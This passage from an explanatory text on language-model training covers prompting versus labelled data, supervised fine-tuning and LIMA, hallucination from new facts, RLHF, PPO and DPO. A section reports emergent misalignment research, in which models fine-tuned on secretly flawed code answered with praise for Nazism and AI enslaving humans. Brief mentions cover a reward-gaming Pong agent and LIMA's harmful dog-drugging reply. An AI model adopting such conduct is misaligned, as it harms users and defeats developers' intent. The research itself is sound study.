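Choosing a few-shot prompt can also require more labels than the prompt contains, because a developer who tries 20 prompts and keeps the best one needs labelled examples to compare them. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) cites earlier evidence that few-shot results look too good when researchers use a large labelled set to make such choices.

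### When prompting is enough

Today's general models can do some of these tasks without examples. In *Poodle* (2025), a prompted model classified 93.7% of a sample of IMDb reviews correctly. This is slightly better than Dai and Le's network, which needed 25,000 labels, but below the 95.4% that Howard and Ruder reached with the same labels. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the prompted model may have read the IMDb reviews during pretraining. Developers have also usually fine-tuned such models on demonstrations, so their performance benefits from other people's labelling even when the prompt contains no examples.

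*Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) measures how many labelled examples a prompt is worth for tables of data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, four general models, including GPT-4o mini, scored between 0.65 and 0.71 without examples. A specialised model scored 0.75 with 16 labelled examples, so pretraining was worth slightly less than 16 labels for these older general models.

Prompting is less reliable on tasks that follow a particular set of rules. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 46 English test sets from recent papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. They gave Jev each paper's label definitions but no examples.

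Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. These included all 8 where the published method had not been trained on the paper's labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had. Of the kinds of task, Jev did best on those with two possible answers, where it matched or beat the published method on 5 of 6. The sample makes prompting look somewhat worse than it usually is, because Šuppa and Kopčan chose many of the papers expecting them to be hard.

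They attributed just over half of the 34 shortfalls to conventions that the label's name does not reveal. In one dataset of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups, even if the posts did not call for violence. Jev took the label literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150. A more capable model could make the same mistake, because the prompt does not contain the rule. Models from three other companies also fell short on every dataset of this kind that the team tested them on.

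If hidden conventions are the problem, stating them in the prompt should help. Doing so added only 2.5 points on average, while a full search for better questions added 14.4. Apparently, some of what a model learns from labels is hard to put into a sentence.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports a similar pattern. General models matched or beat a fine-tuned model at judging whether a text was positive or negative, but fine-tuned models beat most general models at identifying genres and topics, where the categories came from detailed guidelines.

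### What a few hundred labels add

Šuppa and Kopčan also tested several approaches that used 500 training labels in 13 cases where Jev's unaided score was below the published method's. They measured how much of that gap each approach closed. Most approaches also used between 376 and 1,000 validation labels to choose the best version.

| Approach | Training labels | Median share of gap closed | Cost of building it |
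|---|---|---|---|
| Jev with corrected probabilities | 400 | 23% | $0.04 |
| Jev with improved questions and corrected probabilities | 500 | 72% | $1.66 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 500 | 59% | 0.37 hours on a graphics processor |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned | 500 | 97% | 1.03 hours on a graphics processor |

Qwen3.8-27B is a general model with downloadable weights. The team fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With 500 training labels, it scored close to methods that had used each paper's full training set. It reached the published score in 6 of the 13 cases, but in most of these the team had to rebuild part of the test data, so those comparisons are less exact.

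The costs in the table leave out the labels. At 8.3 cents each, the 876 to 1,500 labels used for training and validation would cost between $73 and $125, many times the $1.66 spent searching for better questions.

Other studies also find that a few hundred labels can be enough to beat prompting. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) tests how well models rank political texts by qualities such as how much they were written to impress an audience. On that quality, a small model fine-tuned on 500 labelled pairs ranked the texts better than a 72-billion-parameter model did with its best prompt. The small model needed more pairs before its scores were as accurate as its rankings.

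Fine-tuning can also let a developer use a cheaper model. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.222 at grading essays with a prompt and 0.353 after fine-tuning, where 1 is perfect. The best fine-tuned version performed about as well as GPT-5-mini did with a prompt, though neither was very accurate.

Labels are especially useful when a task has many categories. Jev did not match the published method on any of the five test sets with more than 300 possible labels. In one of them, it had to rank 737 techniques for attacking computer systems, and its only information about each technique was a name and a description.

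Rare categories remain difficult to classify even with a large labelled dataset. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, fine-tuned a small general model to classify terrorist attacks, using 170,623 labelled incidents. Only 613 were hijackings, so an annotator reading records at random would find about one in every 278. Meher made each hijacking count 136 times as much as each bombing in training, but the model still could not identify hijackings reliably. A second model, pretrained on 33 million tokens of text about armed conflict, had an overall accuracy of 79%, compared with 75% for the first, but it also did poorly on the rare categories.

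## What does fine-tuning on written demonstrations change?

After supervised fine-tuning, a model usually continues a request with an answer. The training task is still to predict the next token, but the text is example conversations instead of ordinary documents.

### From conversation to training text

Developers first convert every example to a chat format. Special tokens mark the start and end of each turn and show whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. A conversation may open with a system message, which contains general instructions from the developer. When somebody uses the finished model, software puts the same tokens around their message, adds the token that opens the assistant's turn, and runs the model until it produces the token that ends the turn.

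During fine-tuning the model reads the whole conversation, but usually only the response counts towards the loss:

loss = −(sum of mₜ × ln P(token t | all earlier tokens)) ÷ (sum of mₜ)

Here mₜ is 1 for each token of the response, including the marker that ends it, and 0 for everything else. The model still uses the request to predict the response, but it doesn't need to learn to imitate users' questions, so developers leave predictions of the request's tokens out of the loss.

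*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the user asks how many she sold altogether. The table uses a shortened response, "Natalia sold 48+24 = 72 clips.", with invented probabilities.

| Correct next token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
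|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the request | Not counted | – | Not counted | – |
| Natalia | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| sold | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 48 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| + | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 72 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| clips | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
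| Marker that ends the turn | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The average loss falls from 1.12 to 0.33. The first token is hard for a base model to predict because many things can follow a maths question. The end marker is even harder because ordinary text doesn't contain it. Fine-tuning has less to improve on "72" if the model can already add 48 and 24.

A single example like this would mostly teach the model about Natalia. But thousands of demonstrations on different subjects have little in common except that a useful response follows a request. The parameter changes that lower the loss on all of them therefore mostly make useful responses more likely in general.

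### Converted datasets and open requests

The first large collections of instructions came from existing labelled datasets. FLAN, from Google, and T0, from an open research collaboration, are two models introduced in 2021. Their developers wrote templates that turned each labelled example into a request. An SNLI pair might become "Two dogs are running through a field. Does it follow that there are animals outdoors?", with the response "Yes". Fine-tuning on these requests and responses is called instruction tuning. Both models could also follow instructions for kinds of task that their developers had left out of the training.

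However, most converted responses are only a word or a short phrase, but people ask chatbots to plan holidays and explain contracts. Somebody has to write full responses to open requests like these, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Many authors now call training on either kind of data "instruction tuning".

Training on short answers can hurt a model's performance. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of over 1,600 tasks. This cut its score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 36.9 to 2.8. The model could probably still reason, but it may have learned to answer at once, without writing out the steps.

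### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

How many demonstrations does a model need? Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, suspected that the answer was very few. According to their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. ("Alignment" here means training a model to behave as its users and developers want.)

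"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied 400 of the examples, wikiHow 200, a Reddit forum for short fiction 150 and Super-Natural Instructions 50. The researchers wrote the other 200. They kept only Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person, so that the responses would all sound like the same helpful assistant.

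Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 requests with those of other models from April 2023. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of the same Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The team graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found that 44 met the request and 25 were excellent.

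Further tests used a 7-billion-parameter model, and ChatGPT rated each response from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average rating by about 0.5 points. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. But using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the ratings.

The 1,000 examples contained no conversations of more than one turn, and LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns when the team tested it in conversation. After they added 30 example conversations, it failed in 1 of 46 turns. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model to converse from nothing, so this is good evidence that LIMA already had much of the ability.

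The comparisons with other models are weaker evidence. Responses that were equal or better 43% of the time were worse the other 57%, and people may prefer a confident, well-organised answer without checking that it is right. The people who wrote the test requests had also been in contact with those who wrote the training requests, which probably made the two sets more alike.

### Which tokens change

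Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing models token by token before and after tuning. They generated a response from a tuned model, such as Llama 2 Chat, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

Across 1,000 requests, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or that began a refusal or a warning. In an answer about the smallest breed of dog, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first. The two models also differed less as the response went on.

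If tuning mostly changes how an answer begins and how it sounds, a good prompt should have a similar effect. The team wrote a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a chatbot. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the average rating.

| Base model | Plain prompt | Prompt with three examples | Developer's tuned version |
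|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt closed most of the gap for the weakest model and slightly beat tuning for the other two. The tuned Mistral also wrongly answered that Facebook had not changed its name, while the base model with the prompt correctly answered that it had become Meta.

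However, the share of tokens that change is a poor measure of how much a response changes. A tuned model that begins with "Sorry" instead of "Sure" may go on to refuse, and the base model, given that first word, will tend to predict most of the same refusal. The comparison can therefore count nearly every token as unchanged even when one changed token has produced a completely different answer. Lin and colleagues think tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

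### Do more examples help with reasoning?

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, D, roughly as a power law:

accuracy is proportional to D^(1/b)

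The value of b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8, until accuracy approached 100%.

To find out what was improving, the team had GPT-4o sort the mistakes of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After 100 examples, the model improved little further at following the required format, as the hypothesis predicts, but its reasoning mistakes continued to fall. In maths, total mistakes tracked reasoning mistakes slightly more closely than they tracked formatting mistakes, but this comparison covers only four versions of the model.

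Another experiment casts doubt on preference judgements like those for LIMA. Researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the maths-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the instructions from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA-trained model's response 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time. A judge that prefers wrong answers in a chatty style will make training on style look more effective than it is. The problem is probably smaller for requests that have no single right answer, such as those for parenting advice.

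A model that scores better after fine-tuning may have learned to reason, but Raghavendra and colleagues accept that it may instead have learned to apply reasoning it already had. To determine which happened, researchers would need to define what it means for a model to already have an ability.

### Measuring what fine-tuning adds

A study from 2026 proposes a definition based on program length. For Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, the complexity of a task, given a model, is:

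C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

A program that solved school maths problems without any model would presumably be very long. If a short program can solve them using a pretrained model, most of the necessary information must be in the model. On this definition, the hypothesis is that pretraining makes many hard tasks solvable with short programs.

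Nobody can calculate the shortest possible program, so the team built many programs and recorded the shortest that reached each score. Each program contained a prompt, training examples or a small set of new parameters. The team used the model to compress the text, so examples the model already predicted well took up very little space. They did not count the model or standard software libraries as part of a program's length.

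A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. The base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with a bare prompt. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much larger ones did little better. This helps to reconcile the earlier results, because a tiny amount of information brings out most of the ability, while gaining the last few points can take far more.

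Post-training makes the ability much easier to reach. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to get its best maths score. After the full post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved the score. This may be partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

These lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program may exist. They also measure the amount of information, not the size of the change in behaviour. The instruction "Give a false answer to every question" takes only a few dozen bytes, but a model that followed it would be useless.

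### Teaching a model new facts

If knowledge comes from pretraining, what happens when demonstrations contain facts that the model has not learned? Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions and a base version of Google's PaLM 2. (A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact.)

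The researchers first collected 170 answers from the model to each question, using different prompts. If none was right, as with "Where is Benedict located?" (the correct answer is Hubbard County), they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions was highest, the model had learned few of them and they did little harm. With longer training it learned them all, and its other answers got worse. A simple formula fits the results well:

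test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. In a set with equal numbers of known and unknown examples, learning all the known ones adds about 3.7 points and learning all the unknown ones subtracts about 4.2.

The harm was greatest when every fact in the training set was unknown to the base model. The trained model then correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues think the model was learning a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge did not support.

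Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" largely prevented the decline. When half the facts in the set were unknown, the model trained this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its correct answers covered about 36% of all the questions, compared with 43% for the ordinary version at its best, so the model also withheld some answers it could have given correctly.

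The experiments used one model and very short answers, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a similar problem. Fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged what a model had learned about other people, and mixing in some of the old facts helped only partly. Raghavendra and colleagues got better results by putting the new information in the prompt. After training on multi-step questions, their model answered 71 of 100 such questions about recent news when the prompt included the relevant event, but 55 when it had learned the events through fine-tuning.

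These findings support the part of the hypothesis about knowledge, but not the idea that fine-tuning changes only style. Fine-tuning also affects how well a model recalls what it learned earlier and whether it guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Among facts the base model already knew, training on those it got right only some of the time gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for those it always got right.

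### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley et al. fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. As a side effect, the model began to give harmful answers about subjects unrelated to code.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and the research that followed. The training set had 6,000 requests for code, each with a flawed program as the response. On eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 20% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended. Some praised Nazi ideology or argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

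The rate depends heavily on the questions and the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that it was only 6% on a set of 48 questions that the original team had chosen in advance. It was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 on the selected questions, and nearly zero for weaker models.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same flawed code also did not have it when the user had asked for that code, for example to teach a class on security, so the code alone can't explain the result. One possible explanation is that the model, to predict the flawed code, comes to represent a person who would secretly give users dangerous code. Such a person is probably malicious in other ways too, so representing them would also change the model's answers on other subjects.

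Other teams have since produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. It also appears in base models, so it does not depend on earlier training to be a safe assistant. In one study that Betley and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and a little further training on harmless examples greatly reduced it.

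Several studies have looked for the malicious character inside the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four models. Strengthening single features in a model without this fine-tuning made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, and changing the features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web pages from a pretraining dataset for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features came from such stories, but confirming it would require training a model without them.

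Nadaf identified a small set of directions in the vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one, even when both said the same words. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, so the directions existed before the harmful training. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task it was being trained on, so they may represent more than the speaker's character.

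One of Nadaf's results doesn't fit the explanation about intentions well. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. These rates are low and come from one model, but the difference between harmful and innocent purposes may be less reliable than the GPT-4o results suggest.

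The effect also varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict how misaligned its answer to each question would become. A broad change may be easier to learn than a narrow one, according to earlier work cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

These results partly agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a few thousand examples seem to bring out a character that the model could already represent. But the change goes beyond style, since it affects whether the model tries to help or harm its user. Ordinary fine-tuning is useful because its effects are similarly broad, so 1,000 helpful answers can make a model more helpful on subjects those answers don't cover.

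### The limits of imitation

A model trained on demonstrations learns to copy its demonstrators' mistakes. Raghavendra and colleagues print a training example about which government position the actress Shirley Temple held. The original dataset has the right answer, "Chief of Protocol", but the response in the example ends with "Chief of Staff". The error may be only in the paper, but if it was also in the training data, the model was trained to give the wrong answer.

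Occasional mistakes matter less when other demonstrations contradict them. If nine people in ten get a sum right, the right answer is still the most probable. Mistakes that most people make aren't corrected this way. CSET points out that this kind of training can teach a model to match human performance but not to exceed it.

The loss also treats one response as correct when many would be acceptable. "She sold 72 clips in total" is as good an answer as "Natalia sold 48+24 = 72 clips." But if the demonstration begins with "Natalia", the training step lowers the score for "She", just as it does for a word that would start a wrong answer. The loss is computed token by token, so writing "27" instead of "72" counts as only one wrong token out of ten, even though it makes the whole answer wrong.

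The loss can be a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers. While training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues found that its perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose as its own responses improved, so they chose the final version by reading the model's responses to 50 test requests.

A further problem is that the model is never trained to continue its own writing. At every step of training, the earlier tokens come from the demonstration, whereas in use the model continues from tokens it generated itself. If it writes "48+24 = 62", it has to continue from that error, and the demonstrations may not have included any examples of noticing or correcting one.

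Small risks add up over a long response. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of starting a mistake from which the model does not recover. The chance of generating 500 tokens without such a mistake is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so roughly two responses in five would go wrong. Real mistakes are not independent, and models sometimes correct themselves. But Zhou and colleagues also found that one unlucky choice of token could spoil a response from LIMA.

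LIMA's training set included 13 examples that fully or partly refused a harmful request. When a user asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to make it sleep, LIMA still suggested a drug and explained how to give it. The team could have written another demonstration with a better reply, but learning from the bad reply would require training that scored the model's own responses.

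## How does reinforcement learning turn human preferences into behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is reinforcement learning in which the rewards come from human judgements, usually through a reward model. Most of these judgements are comparisons between two responses.

### Why people compare answers

Writing an excellent answer can take an hour and a good deal of expertise, while choosing the better of two answers may take a minute. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that qualities such as tone, safety and creativity are hard to capture in a single "correct" response. In their example, someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and GPT-4 answers that it is Cyril Ramaphosa but that the user should check a recent source. The person prefers GPT-4's answer and can indicate this without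 writing anything.

If judges scored each answer out of ten instead of comparing answers, one might give a 7 to an answer that another gives a 5, even if they agreed on which answer was better.

Comparisons can also correct errors that are common in the training text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not repeat it in half of its answers.

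A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, far less than a written answer. Developers therefore need many comparisons, or a way to get more use out of each one.

### From backflips to summaries

RLHF in its modern form began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behaviour. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. Comparisons suited this task because it would be hard to write a formula for a good backflip, and nobody could demonstrate one with the robot's body.

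People judged less than 1% of what the robots and game-playing agents did. The reward model scored the rest, so training could use far more experience than people had time to watch. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 human comparisons gave results close to those of training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

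Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep giving feedback as the behaviour changed. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies were very long.

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to pretrained language models. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model to continue texts in a more positive or more descriptive style. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries, however, learned to copy whole sentences from the original text. The judges liked these summaries, but may have been relying on simple rules of thumb.

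Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked much more closely with their judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The researchers trained the judges, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work throughout the project. Before seeing a Reddit post, each judge read its summaries and wrote down what they seemed to mean, which helped reveal ambiguous wording. The judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

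The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, 43% of the time. Some of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, but even after a correction for length, people preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model to the users' about 65% of the time. The models also summarised news articles well without being trained on any.

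This does not show that an hour spent comparing summaries is worth more than an hour writing them. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, while the summaries used to train the imitation model came free from Reddit. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to pay for an equal amount of careful writing to train on, but it cost too much.

### How the reward model learns

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model that has already been through fine-tuning. They replace the last layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that produces a single number for the whole response. This number is the reward, r. The reward model then turns the difference between two rewards into a predicted choice:

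P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

In training, r_w is the reward for the response that the judge preferred and r_l is the reward for the other one. The loss is:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

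Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2 to the full explanation of why the sky is blue and 1 to the bare one. This gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person would prefer the full explanation. The table shows the loss for this gap and others.

| Reward gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Loss if the judge prefers it | Loss if the judge prefers the other |
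|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The training step widens the gap slightly if the judge prefers the full explanation, and narrows it almost three times as strongly (0.73 compared with 0.27) if the judge prefers the bare one. The two effects balance when 73% of judges prefer the full explanation, so the gap comes to reflect how often people choose each answer.

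The reward model uses the difference between two responses' rewards to predict which one people will prefer. Adding 100 to every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged, so developers have to choose where zero is. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average reward of the summaries that Reddit users had written.

The formula also assumes that all judges share the same preferences. If half of them love short answers and the other half love long ones, the best-fitting gap between the scores for short and long answers is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared about length. People also sometimes press the wrong button even when one answer is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of choices were random.

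#### How accurate it gets

A reward model cannot predict individual choices much better than people agree with each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a practitioners' handbook from 2026, considers an accuracy of 68% to 75% on new comparisons good, and warns that a higher figure often means the model has learned accidental clues in the data. The handbook recommends only one pass through the comparisons, because reward models overfit very quickly.

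In the summary project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. But the reward models were sensitive to small changes in meaning. When people made minimal edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time.

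### The reward and the KL penalty

The next stage needs prompts but no human answers. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and writes responses, which the reward model scores. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is the fine-tuned model as it was before this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's. It is the average of ln(policy probability ÷ reference probability) over the policy's own responses. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this movement.

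Take the request about making a neighbour's dog sleep, and suppose for simplicity that only two replies are possible. The reference model names a drug 90% of the time, which gets a reward of 0. The other 10% of the time it suggests talking to the neighbour, which gets a reward of 1. With β at 0.5, we can compare three policies:

| Probability of the better reply | Average reward | KL | Reward minus penalty |
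|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 45% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 |

The best policy gives the better reply about 45% of the time. Always giving it would earn more reward, but the added penalty would outweigh the gain.

To find the best policy in general, consider how much each reply is worth after its share of the penalty:

r − β × ln(policy probability ÷ reference probability)

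At the optimum, this value is the same for every reply. If one reply were worth more than another, the policy could improve by giving it more often. In the example, both replies are worth about 0.25. Solving for the policy probability gives:

best policy probability = reference probability × exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For β = 0.5, the better reply gets 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74 and the worse one gets 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9. Dividing each by their total, 1.64, gives 45% and 55%. A smaller β allows a much larger change:

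| β | Probability of the better reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

A reply that the reference model would almost never write needs a very high reward to become common, because the formula multiplies the reference probability. This is one reason to fine-tune on demonstrations first.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from settling on a single response and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model learned from. If the responses move too far from these, the policy can get high scores for text that people dislike, a problem the next section covers.

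In their own runs with one reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL from 3.8 to 19 nats. Over a summary of 48 tokens, 19 nats means that the policy's tokens were typically about 1.5 times as probable as under the reference model, which multiplies to a factor of over 100 million for the whole summary.

### How PPO changes the policy

The formula for the best policy is no direct use for a real language model, because calculating Z would mean scoring every possible response. Developers instead improve the policy in small steps. For years the usual method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In outline, it repeats four steps:

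1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete response, and the software subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward will follow. The difference between the actual result and this estimate is the advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

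The value model matters because some prompts are easier than others. A reward of 2 is better than expected on a prompt where the policy usually gets 1, but worse than expected on one where it usually gets 3.

The policy makes several updates from each batch, and they could easily go too far. PPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the response. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise, averaged over tokens:

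min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The ratio is the new probability divided by the old one, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 brings no further benefit. If the advantage is negative, the benefit of lowering the probability stops at 0.24. Because the objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, changes in the wrong direction are still penalised in full.

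Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves over the whole run.

PPO takes a lot of computation because the developer has to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model, and the policy has to generate text throughout. For the summaries, the policy generated a million responses during training, and the run for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days.

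### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or any new responses. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r = β × ln(policy probability ÷ reference probability) + β × ln Z

So any policy implies a set of rewards, namely those for which it would be the best policy. Z is still impossible to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same for both responses in a comparison, and it disappears when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives:

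loss = −log σ(β × ln(π(w) ÷ π_ref(w)) − β × ln(π(l) ÷ π_ref(l)))

Here π is the probability that the policy gives a response, π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it, w is the preferred response and l is the rejected one. Everything in this formula is easy to calculate, so the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

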